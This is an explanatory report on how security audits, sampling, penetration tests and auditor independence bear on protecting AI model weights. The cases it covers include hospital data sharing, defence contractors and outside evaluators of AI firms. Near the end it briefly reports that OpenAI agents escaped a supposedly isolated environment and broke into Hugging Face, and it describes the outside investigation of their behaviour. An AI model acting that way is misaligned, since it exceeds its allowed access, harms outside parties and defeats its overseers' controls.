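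Management also chooses which of five categories of criteria the audit covers: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The security criteria always apply, but they are broad. One, for instance, concerns restricting access to protected information, and the company designs its own controls to satisfy it. The AICPA offers examples of what to consider but does not require companies to adopt them. The auditor assesses whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company meets its own commitments and requirements. Two developers can therefore both receive clean SOC 2 reports when one has promised to resist organised criminals and the other has promised "industry-standard" protection.

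A Type 1 report covers a single date. The auditor judges whether the description of the system is fair and whether the controls, as designed, would work if people followed them. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year, and lists each test with its result. If a company requires two people to approve every export of weights, a Type 1 auditor would confirm that the rule exists and that the software can enforce it. A Type 2 auditor might also pick 25 exports from the period and look for both approvals, which could reveal that staff had bypassed the rule.

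In a SOC 2 audit, management may include or carve out a subservice organisation, meaning a supplier whose controls the company depends on. If management carves out a cloud provider, it must still name the kind of service and list the controls it assumes the provider operates, such as guards and locks at the data centre. The auditor examines how the company monitors the provider but does not test those controls. A reader who wants to know about them has to obtain the cloud provider's own SOC 2 report, check that it covers the right data centres and months, and compare its controls with the company's list. This is workable for a bank with a department devoted to suppliers, but few other readers will go to the trouble.

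### ISO 27001: the company draws the boundary

The other common document is a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. It certifies a management system, meaning how an organisation identifies its security risks, decides what to do about them and checks that it has done so. The firms that issue these certificates are accredited, usually by a national body.

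Clause 4.3 of the standard lets the organisation determine the boundaries of its management system. The organisation must consider its circumstances, the requirements of interested parties, and the points where its work depends on other organisations, and it must write the scope down. It may not skip any of the standard's main requirements, but it may apply them to a single product or office. The certificate states the scope, often in only a sentence or two, so a careful reader can at least see that it covers, say, "the provision of the customer platform" and ask about everything else.

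Within the boundary, the organisation assesses its own risks, decides which to accept and selects controls for the rest. It must compare its selection with an annex of 93 controls to make sure it has not overlooked one it needs. It then produces a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for them and whether they are in place, and justifies leaving out any of the 93. The annex includes a control on preventing data leakage, which is roughly what UK Biobank's platform lacked. A company could leave out this control and still be certified if its risk assessment supported the decision.

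The certifying firm examines the developer's reasoning, and a developer that declared theft of its weights an acceptable risk would have to justify that decision. But the standard doesn't specify a minimum defence for an asset of a given value, or a type of attacker that every certified organisation must be able to stop. A company's Statement of Applicability would show what it had decided on both points, but companies seldom publish it.

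### What the AI companies' certificates cover

The leading developers hold both SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In 2025 OpenAI's public security pages described a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering the business and education versions of ChatGPT and the API through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic's trust centre listed SOC 2 reports and an ISO 27001 certificate. Google Cloud published lists of the products its certificates cover, including Vertex AI, the service through which it sells access to Gemini.

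These lists describe what customers buy. Running a model requires its weights, so an audit of the API presumably covers at least some machines that hold a copy. A list of products doesn't show whether the audit also covers the training clusters, the stored checkpoints or the researchers' copies. The system description in a SOC 2 report might, but companies generally release these reports only to customers and prospective customers who agree to keep them confidential.

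In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to obtain a model provider's SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 documents and then confirm that the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure were within scope. A government or insurer could follow this good advice by asking, under a confidentiality agreement, for the page that states the scope. Until somebody does so and reports what was covered, an AI company's certificate is reasonable evidence about the service it sells but very little evidence about its weights as a whole.

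### The Royal Free's audit of its work with DeepMind

A dispute over hospital records shows how the period an audit covers can change what it can establish. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, agreed that DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, could process partial records of about 1.6 million identifiable patients. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, and began using the records that November to test the app's safety. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office later found that the trust had not adequately informed patients, had carried out no privacy impact assessment beforehand, and had failed to show that it needed to hand over so many records.

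The ICO announced its finding in July 2017 and asked the trust to make four commitments. One, according to ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), was to "commission an audit of the trial". But in a statement quoted in ICT&health's *UK hospital receives slap on wrist after sharing data with DeepMind*, the trust promised an audit of "our current processing arrangements with DeepMind". The ICO had just found the trial unlawful, whereas the trust had already had some time to improve the current arrangements. The law firm HSF Kramer took the wider view in its summary, *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), and expected the audit to cover the arrangements for the clinical safety test. The trust's wording was public from the start, so it can't fairly be accused of narrowing the scope in secret.

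The trust commissioned the law firm Linklaters, whose report came out in June 2018. medConfidential quoted the report's exclusions with page numbers. Linklaters had left out any "historical review of issues arising prior to the date of our appointment". According to medConfidential, the report also didn't explain why the trust had collected 1.6 million records, which the ICO and the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of patient data, had asked the trust to explain. medConfidential was a fierce critic of the whole project and also accused DeepMind of hoarding records, but its point about the past matters in practice. It said DeepMind still held data on more than a million former patients. If so, copies made during the excluded period were still in use.

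Linklaters reached a favourable conclusion within the audit's scope. The firm's summary, *Digital health*, states that the trust's use of Streams was lawful, though there was room for improvement. DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* reports that one recommendation was to end a January 2016 memorandum about services that the trust and DeepMind had once planned to develop. DeepMind agreed that the document was no longer relevant. Royal Free London announced that the audit had "revealed nothing that casts doubt" on the security of patient information and had confirmed that appropriate controls were in place. The first statement is worded like limited assurance, while the second would need much more evidence. The announcement did not mention the excluded period.

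Linklaters had not reviewed the events of 2015, and readers lost sight of that limit. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind Health must be transparent to gain public trust, review finds* reported that Linklaters, "in contrast to the ICO", had found the hospital's use of Streams completely lawful, although Linklaters had made no finding on those events to contrast with the ICO's.

The law was disputed, however. The ICO's deputy commissioner, Steve Wood, said that his office could not endorse a third party's audit and reserved its position on medical confidentiality. He also urged the trust to deal with the compliance issues in the audit "swiftly and robustly" (IAPP, *NHS releases audit on use of Streams app*). That August, in *09.08.18 ICO Letter to NDG*, Information Commissioner Denham (2018) asked the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, for her opinion of how Linklaters had treated confidentiality.

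Linklaters had argued that the trust would not breach its duty of confidence if the disclosure would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. In her reply, Caldicott (National Data Guardian, 2018) "fundamentally" disagreed, holding that the test should be what patients would reasonably expect. She said Linklaters had relied heavily on a case about anonymised information, decided before the Human Rights Act came into force, and that later cases supported the opposite view. She also repeated her view that testing an app on 1.6 million identifiable records was not direct care, even if the app would later help to care for patients, and she thought questions remained about whether using so much data was proportionate.

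Much of this criticism is about the audit's criteria, so a wider scope would not have addressed it. Linklaters could have examined every record since 2015, applied the clinician's test to each and still found no breach.

The ICO closed the case in July 2019. Its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) called Linklaters' approach to confidentiality inconsistent with current accepted thinking, but the ICO was satisfied that the trust had done everything required of it. The ICO accepted that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. This partly answered the question about the 1.6 million records two years after the original finding, and it was the regulator who pressed the trust for an answer. The ICO also limited its own assurance to the "current processing" of data in Streams, about which it reported no outstanding concerns.

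### When a narrow scope is good enough

Auditors have sound reasons to work narrowly. A small audit costs less, so organisations are more likely to commission one and to repeat it. The auditor can also test a few things properly instead of asking about everything. The ICO's later audit of the same hospital trust, *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2024), was broader. It covered large subjects, including whether the trust managed information risks in a structured way throughout the organisation, and the ICO carried it out through a desk review of selected policies and interviews with key staff. In the same number of days, an auditor might have established with little doubt whether former employees could still log in to one database.

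State of AI argues that a scoped audit under a non-disclosure agreement lets an outsider check a company's claim about a dangerous capability without publishing the details that make it dangerous. The same arrangement lets an outsider check the defences around model weights without publishing how they work.

A narrow scope can also be honest. Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Final Internal Audit Report New Customer Relationship Management System* covers the security controls the council planned for new software and how it was managing the software's introduction. The auditors stated at the beginning that they had not reviewed the processes for dealing with customers. Because they described the controls as "planned", readers should not take the report as a finding that the finished system was secure.

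A narrow audit scope is defensible as long as the claim based on it is equally narrow. This matters especially for model weights. With most assets, partial coverage gives partial assurance. An inspector who checks half of a warehouse's fire doors has some evidence that the warehouse is safe. But if a developer keeps the same weights in ten places and an auditor finds nine of them well guarded, anyone who steals the tenth copy still has the whole model.

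Several narrow audits can together cover a whole system. For example, a developer's SOC 2 report may leave out its cloud provider, which has its own report. Someone then has to read both reports and confirm that the controls one company assumes are the ones the other operates. A customer or regulator could ask for this check, but the public can't do it from the logos on the companies' websites.

People who rely on an audit's conclusion also need to know what the audit excluded. According to medConfidential's page references, Linklaters disclosed its historical exclusion twice, but the trust's announcement did not mention it. Auditors could make such omissions harder by putting the main exclusion in the same sentence as the opinion. For the hypothetical developer whose researchers keep a second copy of the weights, the sentence might read: "The access controls on the customer-facing servers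 met the criteria from January to March, but we did not examine the research servers, which hold another copy of the same weights."

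## How auditors gather evidence, from self-report to attack tests

An auditor could report that the access controls on a developer's servers met the criteria after one conversation with the head of security, or after hired hackers had spent a month failing to get in. Both reports might state the scope and opinion in the same words, but the evidence from the conversation could more easily be wrong, either by mistake or because somebody wanted to mislead the auditor.

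### Six kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer forbids anyone to copy model weights off its servers unless two managers approve. To check that staff follow this rule, an auditor can rely on the developer's statement, its policy, a record chosen by the developer, a record chosen by the auditor, the auditor's own inspection of logs and settings, or an attempted attack. These are in rough order from easiest to hardest to fake or get wrong.

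If the head of security states that every export has two approvals, the auditor learns what the company claims and who is answerable for it, but little else. She may believe the statement and still be wrong, for example if engineers have found a way around the rule since she introduced it three years ago. A statement is more credible when it is awkward for the speaker. If she volunteers that the rule doesn't apply on the research servers, she is probably right.

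A written policy shows that somebody decided on the rule, and it gives the auditor a text to compare with practice. Policies are most informative when something is missing from them. NHS England found that UK Biobank's documents contained no duty to report incidents immediately, and that finding didn't rely on anyone's account. A complete policy is much less informative, because staff may ignore it or a manager may have written it just before the audit.

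The developer may then hand over an export request from March with two signatures. This shows that staff followed the two-signature rule at least once, but a company where they followed it one time in ten could produce the same request.

If the auditor instead takes the list of all exports and picks 25 herself, the developer can no longer show her only its best cases, and she can begin to estimate how often staff break the rule. But the list still comes from the developer, and staff may add missing approvals before sending her the files she requested. An approval on file also doesn't prove that the managers read the request, or that the engineer exported only what they approved. NHS England's auditors chose their own 25 cases, but UK Biobank supplied both the list and the files.

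Direct inspection lets the auditor check systems herself instead of depending on paperwork. She can see from the server's settings whether the software would block an export with only one approval, and she can search the logs for files that left without a request. Inspection fails if logging was off, if an intruder deleted the entries, or if she accepts screenshots that the company prepared. Settings can also change after she checks them. It helps to compare records kept by different organisations, such as the developer's export log and its cloud provider's record of outgoing traffic. A two-terabyte transfer that appears in only one of them needs explaining.

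Finally, the auditor can have someone try to get a dummy file off the server without two approvals. If the attempt works, the control has failed, even if the policy and the approvals on file are in order.

This order is only approximate. A statement that could expose its author to prosecution may be stronger evidence than a screenshot of a setting. Brundage and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole audits. As their assurance levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and take less for granted.

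### What a sample of 25 can show

Auditors can seldom examine every case, so they examine a sample. If they find no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on the sample's size, whether they would recognise a failure, and whether the list they sampled from was complete.

The calculation is simplest for a simple random sample, in which every case has the same chance of selection, from a list much longer than the sample. If a proportion *p* of all the cases are failures, a single case has a 1 − *p* chance of being sound, and the chance that all *n* cases in the sample are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a sample of 25 cases, that is about 72% if the failure rate is 5% and about 22% if it is 1%.

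An auditor who finds no failures in 25 cases can run the calculation backwards and ask how high the failure rate could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05 gives *p* = 11.3%. If 1,000 hospitals hold copies of a dataset, a clean sample of 25 is thus compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 113 of them mishandling it. (NHS England randomised its sample but made sure that it included certain categories, so these figures apply to it only loosely.)

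So far we have assumed that the auditor recognises every failure in her sample. Suppose she only reviews documents, and four in five failures leave no trace on paper. If 5% of cases are failures, the chance that any one case is a failure she can detect is only 1%. Her chance of finding at least one failure in 25 cases drops from 72% to 22%.

| True failure rate | Chance of catching a failure in 25 cases, if she spots every one | The same, if she spots one in five | Cases needed for a 95% chance, if she spots every one | The same, if she spots one in five |
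|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 5% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 5% | 72% | 22% | 59 | 299 |
| 10% | 93% | 40% | 29 | 149 |

The effect is worse when she finds no failures. If she spots only one failure in five, finding none in 25 files is still compatible with a true failure rate of 56%.

The one-in-five figure is invented, and an auditor will rarely know her own rate. She could estimate it by having a colleague add some files with known failures to the ones she reviews and counting how many she finds. Few readers of an audit report will learn whether anyone did this, but they can ask what a failure would have looked like in the documents the auditor read.

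Some failures leave no trace in the evidence an auditor examines. If someone at a hospital left patient data on an open shared drive, the hospital's contract would contain no sign of it. An auditor who reads only contracts therefore has no chance of spotting that failure, whether she reads 25 or 2,500. A larger sample only tells her more precisely whether the hospitals signed.

A larger sample doesn't fix an incomplete list either. Suppose 1,000 organisations hold a copy of some data, but the list names only 950 because staff lost track of the oldest 50. If those 50 are the only ones that never deleted their copies, the auditor could examine all 950 on the list and truthfully report no failures. To find the rest, she needs a second source that wasn't compiled from the list, such as delivery records or invoices.

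Sampling is also poorly suited to some questions about model weights, because it estimates how common a problem is, and a thief needs only one opening. If 2,000 accounts can reach the weights and only one belongs to an engineer who has left, a random sample of 25 has a 1.25% chance of including that account. The auditor would do better to have a computer compare all 2,000 accounts with the payroll, which takes minutes. She can still use sampling for checks that need human judgement, such as whether managers had a good reason to approve an export.

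### US defence contractors and their own scores

The US Department of Defense relied for years on contractors' own statements about their security, and has since sent its own staff to check some of them. About 200,000 companies supply the department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Many hold "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but still needs protection. Since 2016 the department has required them to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

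The Secretary of Defense asked the DoD Office of Inspector General to find out whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information on their own networks. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the contractor held no such information, or it kept the information on government systems. They assessed the other nine and found deficiencies at all of them. Across the group, these included missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), weak passwords, unrepaired vulnerabilities and poor protection of data on removable media.

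The sample of nine contractors was "nonstatistical", so its results can't be generalized to other contractors. If it had been a simple random sample, the auditors could have concluded with 95% confidence that at least 72% of comparable contractors had deficiencies. The deficiencies also differed in seriousness, and the department disputed some of the criteria. Its chief information office rejected recommendations to require 15-character passwords and to lock accounts after 15 minutes of inactivity. The audit does show that a contractual promise to meet the requirements was poor evidence of meeting them.

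The 17 dropped contractors also point to a problem with the list. Contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved protected information, and the department had no process for tracking which companies held it. The auditors therefore could not add contractors that nobody had recorded, though they could discard names that did not belong in the sample.

The Department of Defense then introduced a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each unmet requirement, down to minus 203. The *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) grades each score by how the assessor reached it. In a Basic assessment, the contractor reviews its own security plan, and the department has only "Low" confidence in the result "because it is a self-generated score". In a Medium assessment, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity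 via new assessment center*, government staff review the plan and interview people. A High assessment also checks that the controls are in place. The consultancy ITG says that even then the assessors need no direct access to the contractor's network, so a High assessment is an inspection rather than an attack test.

Government assessors carried out 117 High assessments between 2019 and 2022 and recorded 883 unmet requirements, about seven and a half per contractor, according to Smithers' *Top Ten CMMC Controls Not Met*, a company's summary of the official data. If the count is complete, the average contractor met more than 90% of the 110 requirements, which is much better than "deficiencies at all nine" suggests. These contractors may not be typical, however, because the early assessments included a pilot at some of the largest, which can afford the most security staff. The data also don't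 pair each contractor's own score with the government's, so they don't show how far contractors had overrated themselves.

*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022), a presentation from the government centre that does these assessments, lists the ten requirements that contractors most often failed to satisfy. They include multifactor authentication, scanning for vulnerabilities, correcting flaws and testing incident response. Three others are reviewing which events to log, raising an alert when logging fails, and analysing the logs. A contractor that neglects these logging requirements may sincerely report that it knows of no intrusion.

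Later official findings agree with the earlier ones but add little about how common the problems are. In 2022 the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that without a way to assess existing contractors, problems like those its auditors had found "could remain undetected". The office's 2023 report, *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information*, drew on five audits and on support for five fraud investigations, according to JD Supra. Investigators choose companies they already suspect, so their cases don't provide a failure rate for other contractors.

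Self-reports can be unflattering. In an annual survey of US defense contractors, the average self-reported score was minus 25 in 2022 and still minus 12 in 2024, according to MeriTalk. Companies had little reason to invent figures that bad. By 2026 scores had risen to a record, but the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their own score was accurate had fallen from 89% to 65% in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Only 67% of respondents had submitted a score at all, and CyberSheath, the company behind the survey, sells compliance services.

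The Department of Defense had meanwhile decided to stop relying on self-assessment for much of the sensitive work. It announced a certification scheme in 2019 to "move away from a 'self-attestation' model of security", according to the rule that established the scheme, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). GAO describes three levels. At Level 1, companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. At Level 2, companies must meet all 110, and those with defence-related information need an outside assessor every three years. At Level 3, companies must meet 24 more, and government staff do the assessment.

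Outside assessment also has weaknesses. In January 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department had no quality check to ensure the scheme's accreditation body authorised only qualified assessment firms. GAO added that the department had not planned for a shortage of assessors.

The outside assessments at Level 2 were due to become a general requirement in November 2026, but that July the department, by then renamed the Department of War, suspended the change. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and kept self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. In September the department told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from contracts. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the suspension was still in force when small contractors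 testified to Congress on 18 November. One witness said his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for an outside assessment, pay for it and fix any problems it revealed.

The costs are a serious objection, though outside assessors account for only part of them. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives the official estimates for a small business as $593,800 with an outside assessor and about $388,600 with self-assessment. Most of the cost therefore remains when a company assesses itself, presumably because it still has to meet the requirements. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also argued that compliance is a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security". She was right, but self-assessment has the same limitations and is also weaker evidence of compliance. The department did not claim to have found contractors'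 own scores more reliable than it had thought.

False scores can also come to light through insiders. In November 2026 two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had knowingly claimed payment while breaking their security obligations. The settlement followed a whistleblower's lawsuit, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026), and the government identified no specific breach. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists missing security plans and inaccurate assessments among the allegations, which cover 2018 to 2024. The settlement does not prove the allegations, but if they are true, the problems lasted more than six years, and a reader who saw only the scores could not have noticed them.

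### Penetration tests and red teams

In a penetration test, hired specialists look for ways into an agreed set of systems, usually for a few days or weeks, and report the weaknesses they find. A red team imitates a particular attacker with a particular goal. For example, it might act as a criminal gang stealing model weights and try to copy a dummy file as large as the real ones. Usually only a few managers know about the exercise, so it also tests whether the security staff notice several terabytes being copied out of the network.

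Attackers combine weaknesses that an auditor with a checklist examines one at a time. For example, a test server might have an old password and a permitted connection to the storage network, and the monitoring software might ignore test servers because they cause too many false alarms. An auditor might rate the password as minor and accept the other two as documented decisions. A red team could use all three to reach the weights.

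An attack test covers different threats depending on where the team starts. A team that starts from the open internet tests the outer defences, while one that starts with an ordinary engineer's account tests what a bribed employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could do. A test that starts only from outside would leave out theft by insiders, one of the likelier ways to lose the weights.

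A successful attack is about as strong as audit evidence gets, because the team can show the dummy file on its own computer. If the developer says it has since closed that route, the team can check by trying again. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this team, with this starting access and under these rules, did not succeed in the time it had.

Even a poor defence will survive some tests. Suppose a competent team has a one-in-ten chance of breaking in within a month. Nine times out of ten, the developer will receive a report that the attack failed. But a state attacker has the patience to make 20 such attempts, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%.

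The rules of a test also exclude much of what a determined attacker would do. A hired team will not normally bribe or threaten an employee, and it can't tamper with a chip supplier's products without the supplier's consent. An ordinary security firm also has few of the attack methods that RAND associated with states. A failed attack by a good firm may support a claim that the weights are safe from ordinary criminals, which corresponds to RAND's lower security levels, but it provides very little evidence about whether they meet SL4 or SL5.

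How strongly a failed attack supports a claim of security depends on details that a company can easily leave out of an announcement. "The system passed a penetration test" could describe two days of automated scanning. Readers can better judge a statement such as "Four people failed to copy the dummy weights in six weeks, starting from an engineer's account, while the security staff did not know about the test," especially if the team adds how far it got. The auditor can also plant known flaws beforehand to check how well the team finds them. If the team finds only one of ten, its failure to find anything else is weak evidence that the system is secure.

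Some of the 2026 incidents that the AI developers published were in effect accidental attack tests. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had got out of a supposedly isolated environment. An auditor who had read the design documents a week earlier would presumably have concluded that the isolation was adequate. Anthropic's three incidents resulted from a misconfiguration at an outside firm that was running tests, so an attack test can itself be dangerous if nobody has checked the environment it runs in. AI agents like these may also make deliberate attack tests cheaper to repeat, although repeated runs of one model are likely to share blind spots and so are not equivalent to tests by independent attackers.

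Confidentiality is not a good reason to refuse such tests. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with penetration testers under carefully controlled terms. To test weight security, the developer can use a dummy file, so the testers never need access to the real weights.

An attack test in June can't reveal whether somebody copied the weights in January. To find that out, the auditor has to check past logs and depends on how well the developer kept and reviewed them, which many US defence contractors did poorly.

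## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

Suppose a red team copies a dummy file of model weights out of a developer's network. The public learns of it only if the team reports it plainly and the developer allows the report to be released, and the team may want more work from the same developer. Auditors call freedom from such pressures independence. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office cites a distinction between independence of mind, which means the auditor is free of influences that compromise her judgement, and independence in appearance, which means she avoids circumstances that would make a reasonable, informed outsider doubt her. Readers can't observe an auditor's state of mind, so they have to judge her independence by her circumstances.

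### Five questions about independence

An auditor's independence depends on who selects her, who pays her, what other business she has with the organization she audits, who controls her access, and who approves what she publishes. Each of these can change what readers learn from her report, even if every sentence in it is true.

A developer can shape an audit's findings by choosing the auditor. For example, three honest firms might bid to audit a developer's weight security. One proposes to read policies for two weeks, another to sample the access logs, and the third to spend six weeks trying to steal a dummy file. The developer hires the first firm, which reads the policies carefully and truthfully reports no nonconformities. By choosing that firm's method, the developer has largely chosen the result.

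Who pays the auditor matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. If three of 25 exports lack a second approval, and the managers say they gave it by phone, an auditor could reasonably record a nonconformity or accept the explanation. An auditor who needs the client's next fee has a reason to accept the explanation, and a report that contains 20 such decisions will be milder than it should be.

An auditor's other business can influence it more than the audit fee. An accountancy firm might earn $200,000 from an audit while its consulting arm expects $20 million from helping customers install the developer's models. The auditors would know, without being told, that a harsh report could put that consulting income at risk.

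A company that controls an auditor's access decides which logs she reads, which engineers she meets and whether a manager sits in on the interviews. She may get only true answers and still miss an old copy of the weights because the one engineer who remembers it isn't on her interview list. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators of AI models often get limited access, information and time, which can reduce the rigour of their work and the confidence it deserves.

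A company with the right to approve publication can delete a finding, but requesting changes to wording and order can hide it nearly as well. For example, a company could ask the auditor to move "Four of the 30 servers kept no logs" from the summary to page 40, where it would still be true but few people would read it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

It is usually impossible to know what an auditor would have reported on different terms, but *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, in which a private firm measured the plant's pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

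The four economists worked with the regulator and 473 plants for two years. About half of the plants kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

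Under the usual arrangement, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the cuts.

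Some auditors worked under both arrangements, and they too reported more truthfully where the plant had neither chosen nor paid them. This suggests that the false readings came from the terms auditors worked under rather than from a few dishonest firms, so an AI developer can't settle doubts about an audit by pointing to the auditor's reputation.

The numbers may not hold for security audits. The experimenters changed selection, payment and checking together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than security. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings and can compare them with a legal limit, whereas two competent security teams may find different weaknesses in the same network and disagree about which ones matter. A back-check would still work for narrow facts, such as whether a former employee's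 account was open, but it would work badly for a judgement that the weights could withstand a criminal gang.

Random assignment also requires several auditors who could each do the job and someone with the power to impose them. Gujarat had many audit firms and a regulator that could punish plants. AI has a handful of developers and few organisations able to examine them, and a developer that lets auditors in voluntarily can refuse one it doesn't like. Assigning a new firm each year would give more people confidential knowledge of the defences. A central fund would be easier to copy, because it needs only money and someone other than the developer to hold it.

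### Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. CNBC (2026) reported that the pledges left open how the evaluators would be funded, what access they would have and who they would report to.

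Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly because it was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", which would be close to the Gujarat arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Faculty's testers may be scrupulous, but Accenture presumably does better when customers trust Anthropic's models.

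A group of evaluators objected to ties of this kind in an open letter that September. They argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would probably not meet. They also asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

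Control of the findings soon became the main dispute. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

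The denials and the accusation are partly compatible. Reuters saw a contract of a kind the companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers nearly everything an evaluator learns on the premises, the company can block publication of most of the report without requesting a separate right to approve it.

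On 15 October Anthropic published terms that gave up some of the control it was reportedly still seeking on 5 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

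METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, was the first evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff received Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It also encouraged employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

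This is a considerable advance on METR's early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody should regard those tests as audits.

The lowest tier is harder to reconcile with Amodei's promise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, so SecureBio's future terms depend on the company whose report it is reviewing. Appdated, a German technology site, places Faculty in the middle tier.

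METR's finances protect it better than Faculty's do. METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Losing a developer's goodwill would not bankrupt METR, but it would make its work much harder, because METR cannot buy access to an unreleased model.

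### OpenAI's evaluators and its dismissed staff

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

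OpenAI planned a two-day visit but eventually invited the investigators for six days over three visits. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, and they substantially revised and expanded their report. If they had stopped after two days, their conclusions would have been honest but based on evidence OpenAI had selected.

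OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a general account of the terms. For example, it limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

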